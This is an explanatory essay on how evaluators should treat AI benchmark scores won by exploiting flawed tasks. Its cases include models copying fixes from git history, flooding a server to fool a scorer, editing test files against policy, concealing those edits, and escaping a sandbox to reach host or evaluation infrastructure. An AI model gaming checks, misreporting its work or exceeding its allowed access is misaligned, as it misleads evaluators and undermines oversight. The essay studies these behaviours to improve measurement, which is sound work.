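# When Evaluators Should Retroactively Overturn Scores Won by Exploiting Flawed Tasks

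## How a flawed task produces a false score

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, and people often treat a model's percentage on a well-known benchmark as a measure of its ability at a whole kind of work, such as programming. Sometimes part of that percentage comes from a loophole. For example, the model could open a file containing the answer, or the checking program accepted something that did not solve the problem. The evaluator can usually close the loophole for future attempts, but the scores already on record are harder to deal with. The evaluator can keep them, remove them or test the models again, and the choice may determine which model ranks first. Contest organisers face the same problem, as do engineers who train models by rewarding successful attempts.

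### What fixes a score

Everything that determines what earns a score makes up the task definition. It has four parts:

- the instructions, which tell the model what to do
- the stated rules, which limit how it may do it
- the environment, meaning the computer system it works in, with whatever files, tools and network access that system contains
- the scorer, usually a program, which turns the result into a number

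The intended task is what the evaluator meant to test, and the task's definition may not capture it. An exploit is a way of earning the score through a gap between the two, and a model that uses one is reward hacking. Automatic scoring makes such gaps easy to miss because a program checks only what someone wrote it to check. An examiner in the room can see a student copying from the answer sheet, but a program that receives only the finished answer has no record of how it was produced.

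Any of the four parts can be at fault. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software, some tasks have had flawed instructions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes several tasks whose bug report already contained the human programmer's fix word for word, including which files to change. A model that follows such a report breaks no rule, but its success shows very little about its ability to repair bugs.

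A task's rules can be too loose or too strict. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that it had not barred models from looking up walkthroughs during tests on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Its rules for CVE-Bench, another security benchmark, barred models from looking up any additional information about a software flaw. Read literally, that ruled out downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do.

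A flawed task can make scores too high or too low. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added tests to SWE-bench tasks and found 345 wrong repairs that had passed the original tests, enough to affect 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports a milder form of the problem. Software maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tasks in the original, larger SWE-bench were hard or impossible to solve, so the benchmark underestimated the models.

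The environment is the remaining part, and it produced the best-known case.

### The git-history loophole

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task began as a bug report on GitHub, where the projects keep their code, and has a known answer, the change a human programmer made to fix the bug. The model receives only the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark. The model then edits the code. A program called a harness runs the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and records its messages and actions in a transcript.

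The project's own tests determine whether a task counts as resolved. Some tests failed before the human fix and must now pass. Others already passed and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. A task is resolved only if all these tests pass. The headline score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

Programmers keep track of changes with a tool called git, which stores each saved change as a commit. A copy of a project normally includes every commit ever made, and for an old bug that means years of later work, the fix included. Epoch AI published the script that prepared one such task. Its relevant steps were these:

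1. `git clone` copied the project with its full history.
2. `git reset --hard` took the files back to the commit just before the fix.
3. `git remote remove origin` cut the link to GitHub, so that the model could not simply fetch newer code from there.

None of these steps deletes the later commits. Projects label their released versions with tags, and a tag from a later release still leads to everything that went into that release. The ordinary command `git log` lists commits backwards from the current one, so it would show only the past. With the option `--all`, it follows every label, including future ones. An Epoch AI engineer described the danger before anyone reported a model using it. He wrote that a model could check out a future tag, or recover unlabelled commits with a git command meant for finding lost work, but he thought this was unlikely to matter for the models of the time.

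By September 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 4 Sonnet had searched the complete commit log while working on the task pytest-6202, a bug in the Python testing tool pytest, and found the later commit that fixed the bug. It reasoned that this was "a real bug that was already identified and fixed in later versions", noted that its own copy was version 5.2.4, and began applying the same fix. The tests could not distinguish a copied fix from one the model had worked out itself, because the copied fix was also correct. The model had earned the point under the task definition, but the point was false as a measure of whether it could find and repair a bug from a report.

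People found the loophole by reading transcripts. Researchers reported it as issue 465 on SWE-bench's public issue tracker, where Jacob Kahn posted the full pytest transcript. Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had read many transcripts and that only recent models seemed to have begun using the loophole. They called it a classic bug. They already had code to remove later commit history and had mistakenly believed it was sufficient. They fixed the problem by making a new version of the containers, the sealed packages of files and software in which the tasks run, without the relevant commits.

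Definitions of cheating differ on whether the model was at fault, but looking through a project's history is a normal way to understand a bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found an agent doing much the same thing on a security task, notes that a developer would have done so too, and blames the benchmark's structure. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, treats reading past commits as debugging but reading the future fix as a leak. How to repair the task depends on which parts of the history count as legitimate evidence. Deleting only the later commits leaves the model with what a human developer would have had. Deleting the whole history, as the security benchmark does by default, is simpler but also removes some legitimate evidence.

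### What happened to the recorded scores

The maintainers repaired the containers but, as far as their public statements show, did not re-run or remove the affected leaderboard entries. In November 2026, the news list on SWE-bench's front page still had no notice of corrected entries.

One team member's reason at the time was that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and did not change the overall picture. That may well be right, but there was little evidence for it. The issue-thread comment the team member cited described only a quick preliminary search, and said there was no method for checking existing transcripts automatically. SWE-bench does publish the logs of leaderboard submissions, which CAISI credits with letting community members go back and assess the impact.

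In November 2025 John Yang of the SWE-bench team checked old submissions for repairs that exactly matched the human ones. SWE-bench (2025) reported that an average of 6.7% of the repairs in a Verified submission matched, and that no normal submission exceeded 13%. A single outlier, at 78.7%, came from someone uploading the wrong file. The team said it would query any future submission above 20%. This kind of check can expose submitter cheating, in which the people entering a system feed it the answers. The check was not aimed at the git loophole and would detect it poorly. A model that used the loophole on a few tasks would stay far below the threshold, and one that read the fix and wrote it slightly differently would produce no exact match.

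The number of points the loophole added on SWE-bench Verified is therefore uncertain. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared runs with and without the later commits on SWE-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark with the same leak. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% with the commits and 50.58% without them, while some other models' scores barely changed. These results don't tell us the size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified, because the models are newer and the tasks are different. They do show that this kind of leak can distort comparisons between models, because only some models search the history. The 2025 repair also didn't reach every related benchmark. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that later commits were still accessible in some environments of SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends the tasks to other programming languages.

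### The possible responses

An evaluator who finds that a recorded score came partly from an exploit can do any of the following.

- Let it stand: the score stays as it is.
- Annotate: the score stays, with a published warning beside it.
- Rescore to zero: the exploited attempt now counts as a failure.
- Drop the attempt: it leaves both the successes and the total.
- Re-run: the model tries the repaired task, and the new result replaces the old one.
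- Remove the entry: everything that model or team scored comes off the table.
- Retire the benchmark: the evaluator stops using it to compare anyone.

Rescoring uses existing attempts, so it can take much less compute than re-running the agents. SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* (2026) documents a command that re-grades saved logs without restarting the containers. That command alone would not correct scores won through the git loophole, because the copied fixes would pass the same tests again, so evaluators also have to check the transcripts. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) automated this check for its own experiments, in which the agents were not supposed to inspect the git history. Where the harness could not block the commands, the paper counted any successful run whose transcript contained `git log` or `git show` as a failure. This method takes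 little effort, but it can reject legitimate successes because both commands have innocent uses.

Re-running models avoids having to judge each transcript, but it isolates the effect of a loophole only if nothing else changes. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's guide to its own runs, reports that Epoch AI re-evaluated key models in February 2026 on a setup that deletes later history. Scores rose significantly, but the tools, environments and token limits had been overhauled at the same time, so the new scores don't show the effect of closing the loophole. Epoch AI also now annotates the whole benchmark as "Flawed".

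Retroactive correction changes a result already recorded under the old task definition, while prospective correction fixes the task for future attempts and leaves the record alone. An evaluator can do either or both. SWE-bench's new containers were prospective, and so was the much larger overhaul in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. Hardly anyone objects to prospective correction once a flaw is known, but on its own it leaves scores earned with the loophole open in the same column as scores earned after it was closed. Version labels help readers tell them apart. SWE-bench prints a release number beside results from its standard agent and warns that releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, although that is because the agent was redesigned and has nothing to do with git.

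### Who relies on the score

Most people who use public benchmark scores had no part in producing them. Companies quote the scores when they release a model, customers and researchers use them to compare models, and Epoch AI says that policymakers already use its benchmark data. These readers want to know how a model will perform on work outside the benchmark, and a loophole makes the score an unreliable guide to that. Loopholes also distort rankings. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, points out that exploitable tasks in effect penalise models that follow the intended meaning of the instructions more closely.

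Contestants in a competition work hard and care a great deal about where they finish. The most relevant example here is the capture-the-flag contest, in which teams attack deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, and submit it to a server for points. The server awards the points regardless of how the team got the flag. Competitors call it an unintended solution when a team gets the flag by a route the challenge's author did not foresee. Taking the points away afterwards can change the rank of nearby teams, including teams that chose which challenges to attempt based on the published scoring.

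In the third setting, reinforcement learning (RL), the first user of the score is a program. RL trains a model by having it make many attempts at a task. A scorer gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the kinds of attempt that earned more reward become more likely. The algorithm has access only to the rewards, not to the intended task, so it also reinforces exploits that earn more reward.

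Training tasks can be of the same kind as benchmark tasks. Those in *FrogNano* give a reward of 1 if every hidden test passes, and their repositories also contain future commits. One of SWE-bench's maintainers suspected that the models caught reading git history in 2025 had picked up the habit from reward hacking in training. The developer, and later everyone who uses the model, relies on the reward to produce a model that does the intended task. A leaderboard entry can be corrected by editing a number, but by the time an engineer notices a bad reward in a training log, the algorithm may already have adjusted the model in response, and editing the log does not undo that.

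## Exploits, broken rules and legitimate unexpected solutions

Before overturning a score, an evaluator has to establish how the model came by it. Four kinds of case come up, and people call most of them cheating:

- Breaking a stated rule. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding models a written policy against editing test files, and some of them edited the files anyway.
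- Defeating the evaluator's intent without breaking a stated rule. Models that copied fixes out of SWE-bench's git history did this.
- Solving the intended task by an unexpected route. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a 2024 safety report on the models o1-preview and o1-mini, describes a capture-the-flag challenge whose authors had an advanced Python technique in mind. A model got the flag with a simple one.
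- Submitter cheating. The company OpenBlock entered an agent on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with encrypted solutions stored in the agent's program file.

Whether a solution is an exploit or just clever depends on what the evaluator meant to test. If the Python challenge was meant to test that one advanced technique, the simple route bypassed it. If it was meant to test whether a contestant could get the flag out of the supplied program, the solution was fair. OpenAI counted it as a success. In a footnote on its professional-level challenges, OpenAI said that most of the solutions its models found were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen.

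### Four working definitions

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the model solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a rule, and regardless of whether it understood, or should have understood, that the evaluator would not want such a solution. CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

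Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it produces something that satisfies the scorer without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between faulty rewards and loosely constrained environments, but calls the boundary fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly specify a task. Engineers can use these distinctions to decide what to repair, but not to settle whether the model did anything wrong.

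In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts an action as cheating if it meets two conditions. The action must be out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed, and the model must take it to reach a goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit. AISI applies this definition to security tests in which each task has a defined scope and rules. It includes attempts as well as successes, and does not use the word "cheating" to imply that the model intended to deceive.

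In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, when the model should have solved the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Exploiting a bug therefore counts as cheating even if no rule forbids it. METR's standard method is to mark such attempts as failures.

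Terminal-Bench divides cases by who was responsible. Reward hacking means that a model exploits a loophole to resolve a task without showing the ability the task was meant to test. Cheating means that the submitter altered the benchmark to give their agent an advantage, or gave the agent information about specific tasks. The other three definitions cover only what the model does, so they don't cover an agent that was given the answers in advance, even though its score doesn't measure its ability.

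The definitions also differ on whether failed attempts count. SWE-bench restores its test files before grading, so models that edited them during CAISI's runs gained nothing. CAISI still lists this as "unsuccessful cheating", though its formal definition, read strictly, covers only a model that solves the task. AISI would count the attempt if the edit was out of scope or against the rules. A failed exploit leaves no score to overturn, but it still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

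### A case on which the definitions disagree

Each task in CVE-Bench names a known software flaw that the model has to use to attack a server, and the scorer checks the server for a particular effect. In one of CAISI's runs, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to send the server into an infinite loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. At the time, CAISI's instructions did not state that the model had to use the named flaw.

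CAISI calls this grader gaming. Terminal-Bench's definition of reward hacking also fits, because the model never showed that it could exploit the flaw. METR's probably fits, if a scorer that accepts any outage counts as a bug. AISI's is harder to apply. The task was to attack this server and make it unresponsive, and no rule limited the means, so read literally, the action was neither out of scope nor disallowed. An evaluator could reply that the named flaw set the scope, but that relies on a rule the task never stated.

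CAISI responded by rewriting its instructions to let a model download and inspect the target's source code, but not look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. If a model causes the required effect without exploiting the named flaw, "the task will end but your attempt will be judged a failure". Read literally, the old instructions prohibited the download but not the flooding attack, so an evaluator who judged the old runs only by the written rules would have failed honest work and passed the exploit.

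The new wording also makes future decisions easier. A model that floods the server now breaks a stated rule, so all four definitions cover it. But flooding runs from before the rule are no better as evidence of skill than those after it. At least 4.8% of the attempts in CAISI's CVE-Bench logs succeeded through such bypasses.

Evaluators can remove the need for a rule by changing the scorer or the environment, without having to decide what an agent understood. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang found that an agent based on GPT-4o repeatedly succeeded at a fairly complex task by contacting a forbidden server itself, instead of making a web application contact it. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and success rates fell by up to 10%. In nine other tasks, the scorer had accepted an attack command that might never run. They now require the agent to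 extract specific data, and success rates on those tasks fell by up to 32.5%.

### When the target never starts

OpenAI reported an early and much-discussed case in 2024. A version of o1-preview without its additional safety training attempted a capture-the-flag challenge. It was meant to find and exploit a weakness in software on a target machine, but a bug in OpenAI's test system kept the target from starting. While looking for the target, the model discovered that a misconfiguration gave it access to the host, the machine running the test. After trying and failing to repair the target, it used the host to start a modified copy, which revealed the flag.

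OpenAI described this under the heading of reward hacking but called it "benign" and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from models. It also saw key elements of power seeking in the model's behavior, because the model gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible. When it released the full o1 model that December, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had not again observed this reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks.

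All four definitions probably cover the case. A bug had exposed the host, which was not the target, and the model never showed that it could break into the software. Recording a success would therefore be wrong, but recording a failure would be misleading because the model never had a working target to attack. In its account, OpenAI mentions no stated rule that the model broke.

A similar fault at AISI led to more worrying behaviour. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a security test so that nobody could solve it. The model under test persisted, writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Because the exploit failed, there was no false success to deal with, unlike in the o1-preview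 case. But the behaviour was serious, whereas there was little to blame o1-preview for.

### Valid scores and wrongdoing

Whether a score is valid is a question about evidence: does this pass show the ability the task was meant to test? Whether anyone did wrong is a question about conduct. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, built this separation into their labels for passing attempts. The researchers, who work at the evaluation company Scale AI, treat a pass as legitimate unless there is evidence that the solution does not reflect the intended ability. In that case the pass is unearned. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the transcript also shows three things:

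- a concrete bypass, manipulation or misrepresentation
- a knowing choice to use it, unless the act is deceptive in itself
- an effect, or an intended effect, on the grade

One violation came from a Terminal-Bench task in which the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a constant for its calculation, and the only justification for the constant was that it gave a result beginning with those six characters. On a different benchmark, an agent wrote all seven of the tests it had been asked for, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. It still got full credit. Luo and colleagues call that pass unearned but not a violation, and attribute it to a weak scorer or a badly matched specification. "Unearned" is debatable, since seven working tests are decent evidence that the agent can write tests.

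A third example shows that not all wrongdoing counts as a "violation". An agent fetched a web page and received only a fragment of its introduction. It then misled the user by saying "The article states it directly", though the text it had received contained no such statement. The attempt passed. Luo and colleagues suspect fabrication, but found no evidence that the false claim targeted a weakness in the grading or produced the pass.

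A model can also break a rule and still earn its score. Gomez tested eight models on nine programming problems with defective checkers, some of which rejected valid solutions. Any run that edited the test files counted as reward hacking, however good its solution was. Across the four main experimental conditions, 95 runs edited the test files. Independent checks found correct solutions in 70 of them, and the altered checker passed a wrong answer in only 10. Of the 70 runs with correct solutions, 24 broke an explicit rule, because they came from the two conditions that included the policy against editing tests.

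AISI's definition would probably class all 24 as cheating, while CAISI's might class none that way, because the answers were correct and counting them as successes would accurately measure programming ability. The flooding attack was the reverse case, because it broke no rule but produced a false success. Gomez keeps two tallies, recording the run as reward hacking while still counting the correct solution towards the model's solve rate. The reasons given for judging the act are that researchers can fix such a standard in advance, that it matches the wording of the policy, and that it does not depend on who later checks the solutions. Users also have a reason to care, because the submitted answer disclosed the edit in only 3 of the 95 runs.

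### Whether blame should affect the decision

Whether a model is to blame for an exploit should have very little effect on its leaderboard score. Readers use the score to judge what the model can do, and a copied answer is equally uninformative whether or not the model knew that copying was wrong. If evaluators overturned only blameworthy passes, most of the points won by copying answers from git history would stand, because looking through a project's history is ordinary practice.

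Blame is also hard to establish. When AISI asked models about their own cheating attempts, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. METR believes that the wording of task instructions can affect how often models cheat. If so, poorly worded instructions may explain some of the behavior that looks like bad character in a model.

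Blame does matter for other decisions. A developer deciding whether to give a model access to real systems needs to know if it ignores explicit prohibitions. The kind of fault also affects how the evaluator should fix the task. A better-written rule won't help much with a model that knowingly breaks rules, so the evaluator will have to block the exploit itself.

Intent matters most when judging submitters. The company QuantFlow uploaded each task's test folder along with its agent, Pilot, and said this was an accident left over from its own testing code. That may be true, but the results were still invalid, so Terminal-Bench removed the entry. The explanation was relevant only to whether QuantFlow could return, and Terminal-Bench invited it to resubmit. OpenBlock had changed the time limits in an earlier entry and said it had not known this was cheating. Encrypting the solutions, as it did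 in its later entry, is much harder to explain as an accident, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Deliberate cheating of that kind gives readers a reason to doubt the whole entry, including tasks where nobody has found a problem. A model's use of one loophole casts much less doubt on tasks that don't contain it, which is roughly why Terminal-Bench zeroes single attempts for reward hacking and removes whole entries for cheating.

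It can be unclear whether the model or the submitter is responsible for an exploit. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench lists this among its instances of cheating, yet it rescored those runs to zero, its penalty for reward hacking. The agent fetched the answers itself, but the submitter decides how an agent starts work and whether it searches the web. Nothing in Terminal-Bench's account suggests that ForgeCode planned this, but another company could design an agent likely to find the answers and then blame the model.

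### Credit wrongly denied

A flawed task can also deny credit that a model has earned. Zhu and colleagues allow for this in their standard for a sound benchmark, which is that an agent should be scored as successful if, and only if, it completes the task. The "if" rules out scorers that reject good work. What counts as good work can be as contentious as what counts as an exploit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced a good example on τ²-bench, in which models act as customer service agents and must follow a company's written policy. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the scorer counts refusal as the correct response. Anthropic found that the model got round the ban in two ways. In some cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one. In others it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights. The policy allowed both steps, since basic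 economy bookings could be upgraded and flights in the higher cabin could be changed. The model's reasoning showed sympathy for the simulated customers, one of whom needed to travel after a death in the family. The scorer marked these attempts as failures.

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", while granting that such a path could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The more detailed system card says the route complied with the policy and led to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The announcement was written to sell a product, but both descriptions are fair. The disagreement is about the intended task. If the model was supposed to help customers in any way the written policy permitted, it deserved a pass. If it was supposed to apply the policy as the airline meant it, the failure was correct,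 but the benchmark was a poor test because a model that never noticed the route got the same mark as one that noticed it and held back.

The definitions from CAISI, METR and Terminal-Bench don't help much here because they cover exploits that gain points, and this one lost points. In a small experiment by Anthropic, the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that its aim was to prevent any path to a modification. The model could follow the intent once it was written down, so the original failures were at least partly due to the instructions.

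Anthropic also built a corrected version of the airline section and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors. The results changed a great deal:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same on the original tasks but more than ten points apart on the corrected ones. The change can't be attributed to the loopholes alone, because Anthropic fixed several other faults in set-up and grading at the same time. Anthropic advises against using the original section to compare models.

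The older τ-bench had more obvious faults. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a benchmark page hosted at Princeton, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives examples, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights when the policy prohibited it, so a model that followed the policy would fail. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited the benchmark, also found contradictory booking policies and customers who asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had several on file. It concluded that these faults limit the scores a model can reach and make it harder to distinguish between models.

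Evaluators can easily miss errors of this kind if they look only for exploits. Luo and colleagues examined only passing attempts, and Terminal-Bench planned to run its automated judge only on passing ones. This makes sense for finding false successes, but it can only lower scores. Users reported many of Terminal-Bench's other faults. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and models then passed several that none had solved before. Scores rose most on tasks where outdated components, mismatched computing resources or faulty specifications had caused models to fail.

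## Counting, zeroing, dropping or re-running exploited attempts

After finding exploited passes, an evaluator must decide what score to publish. They can count the passes as successes, rescore them to zero, drop them, or re-run the model on repaired tasks. The resulting scores can differ greatly because each option relies on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the exploit.

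### The assumption behind each treatment

Suppose the score estimates how often a model would succeed within the intended constraints. Let *s* be the share of attempts in which the model solved the task properly and *e* the share it won by an exploit. The rest failed. Let *q* be the chance that the model would have solved an exploited task properly if the exploit had not existed. The evaluator wants to know *s* + *qe*, the share of proper successes plus the share of exploited attempts that would have succeeded properly anyway.

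| Treatment | Score it gives | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | *s* + *e* | *q* = 1 |
| Rescore to zero | *s* | *q* = 0 |
| Drop | *s* / (1 − *e*) | *q* = *s* / (1 − *e*) |
| Re-run on repaired tasks | an estimate of *s* + *qe* | *q* can take any value |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, exploits 20 and fails 30. If it could have solved half of the exploited tasks properly, its true score is 60%. Counting the exploits gives 70%, zeroing them gives 50%, and dropping them gives 62.5% (50 out of 80).

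If the evaluator has identified the exploits correctly, counting exploited attempts as successes never understates the model's ability, and zeroing them never overstates it. Dropping them can err in either direction, and is correct only if the model would have solved the exploited tasks at the same rate as the others. If the model exploits tasks when it is stuck, dropping those attempts makes it look too good, because it would have failed most of them. If it takes shortcuts on easy tasks, dropping them makes it look too weak.

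Zeroing exploited attempts measures how often the model does the job properly when a loophole is available. A company whose own systems are full of loopholes might care more about that than about what the model could do without them. But the score then depends on both the model's ability and its tendency to exploit. If a change to the prompt makes the model exploit more often, its score falls even though it has not become worse at the work.

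Re-running is the only treatment that measures *q* instead of assuming it, but it works only if the evaluator closes the loophole first. Repeating an attempt in the old environment until the model happens not to use the exploit has the same effect as dropping the exploited attempts, and it costs more.

### A worked case: Opus 4.8 Max

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and has its own coding model, published figures in 2026 that allow a comparison of all four treatments on real data. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's standard harness. An AI auditor read 731 of the model's full transcripts, along with the problems but not the results, and judged whether the model had worked out each fix or retrieved it. The auditor found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful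 attempts.

In 57% of transcripts, the model found the fix or the repaired file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's git history for the future commit, which was possible because Cursor's copies of the containers were older than SWE-bench's repair. One agent found a web page that showed a task's hidden tests and the human fix. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

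Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces the git history with a single commit before the model starts and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to approved sites for installing software packages. The model scored 73.0% on this harness.

With these figures, the exploited share *e* is 63% of 87.1%, or about 54.9%, which leaves about 32.2% for *s*.

| Treatment | Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro |
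|---|---|
| Count as successes | 87.1% |
| Rescore to zero | about 32% |
| Drop | about 71% |
| Re-run on the sealed harness | 73.0% |

Solving 32.2 + 54.9*q* = 73.0 gives *q* ≈ 0.74, so Opus 4.8 Max could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks on which it looked up the answer. Counting the lookups overstated its ability by 14 points, but zeroing them would have understated it by 41. Zeroing would also have put Opus far below the 54.0% that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored on the sealed harness, where Opus beat Composer by 19 points.

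Dropping came within two points of the re-run. With 731 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 73% by about three points either way, so that difference means little. Dropping did well here because *q* happened to be close to the model's success rate on the remaining tasks, which suggests that Opus 4.8 Max was looking up answers routinely rather than as a last resort. Another model might behave differently, so this result doesn't show that dropping works in general. The 71% also depends on leaving failed lookups in the total. Dropping those too would raise it.

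### How far to trust the estimate

The value of 0.74 comes from attributing the whole difference between two runs to the exploited tasks, which may be wrong for several reasons. The exploited tasks are not a random sample, so their *q* gives no information about the tasks the model solved properly or failed. Sealing the harness also removed legitimate help, because the model could no longer read documentation on the web or look through the project's past commits. If the model lost some legitimate successes as a result, the real *q* is higher. A loss of three points on the other tasks would put it at about 0.80. Models' results also vary between attempts, so some tasks would have changed from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, even with the same harness.

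The size of the drop is also easy to misread. Under the formula, closing the loophole lowers a model's score by (1 − *q*)*e*. The drop can be small because the model seldom uses the loophole, or because it uses it constantly on tasks it could have solved anyway. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, and concluded from such comparisons that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. That is plausible, but the drop in score doesn't establish it without an audit of the older model's transcripts.

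The drop can also vary for the same model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that Opus 4.6 lost nearly seven points on the same benchmark when the later commits were removed. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that models tried more exploits when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Cursor also has commercial interests here, since it competes with Anthropic in coding models and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the article also reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, and that Cursor does not treat the higher figure as reliable. A company trying to flatter its own product would probably have left that out.

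### METR's time horizon

On an ordinary benchmark, how evaluators treat exploits can't change the score by more than *e*. Some measures are much more sensitive to this choice. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, and the model may be much quicker.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can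 be written as

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number *b* sets how quickly success falls off each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*.

Because of that exponent, a modest change in the results can change the horizon greatly. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and an evaluator's decision about exploits raises *a* by 1. The average success rate across the tasks rises by less than 25 percentage points, but the horizon quadruples.

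The curve is also least certain at the long end, which matters most for the strongest models. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimates are rough even when exploits are not in dispute. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

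Two numbers determine the curve's whole shape, so extra successes on very hard tasks can flatten it and reduce the predicted success on easier ones. The same METR author points out that this can lower a model's 80% horizon, the task length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Counting exploits on the longest tasks as successes could therefore make a model look more capable by one measure and less reliable by the other.

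### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

METR's procedure is to flag suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then decide which to rescore. It normally marks confirmed cheating as a failure, but this time it also published the alternatives:

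| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. Dropping the exploited attempts worked so badly because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Dropping exploited attempts before fitting a curve amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as it did on honest attempts at tasks of similar length. When no honest attempts of that length remain, the fit extrapolates from much shorter tasks.

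METR did not endorse any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and 270 hours was far beyond the range its tasks can measure. METR did not report a re-run on repaired tasks, which would have shown how many of the exploited tasks the model could solve without cheating.

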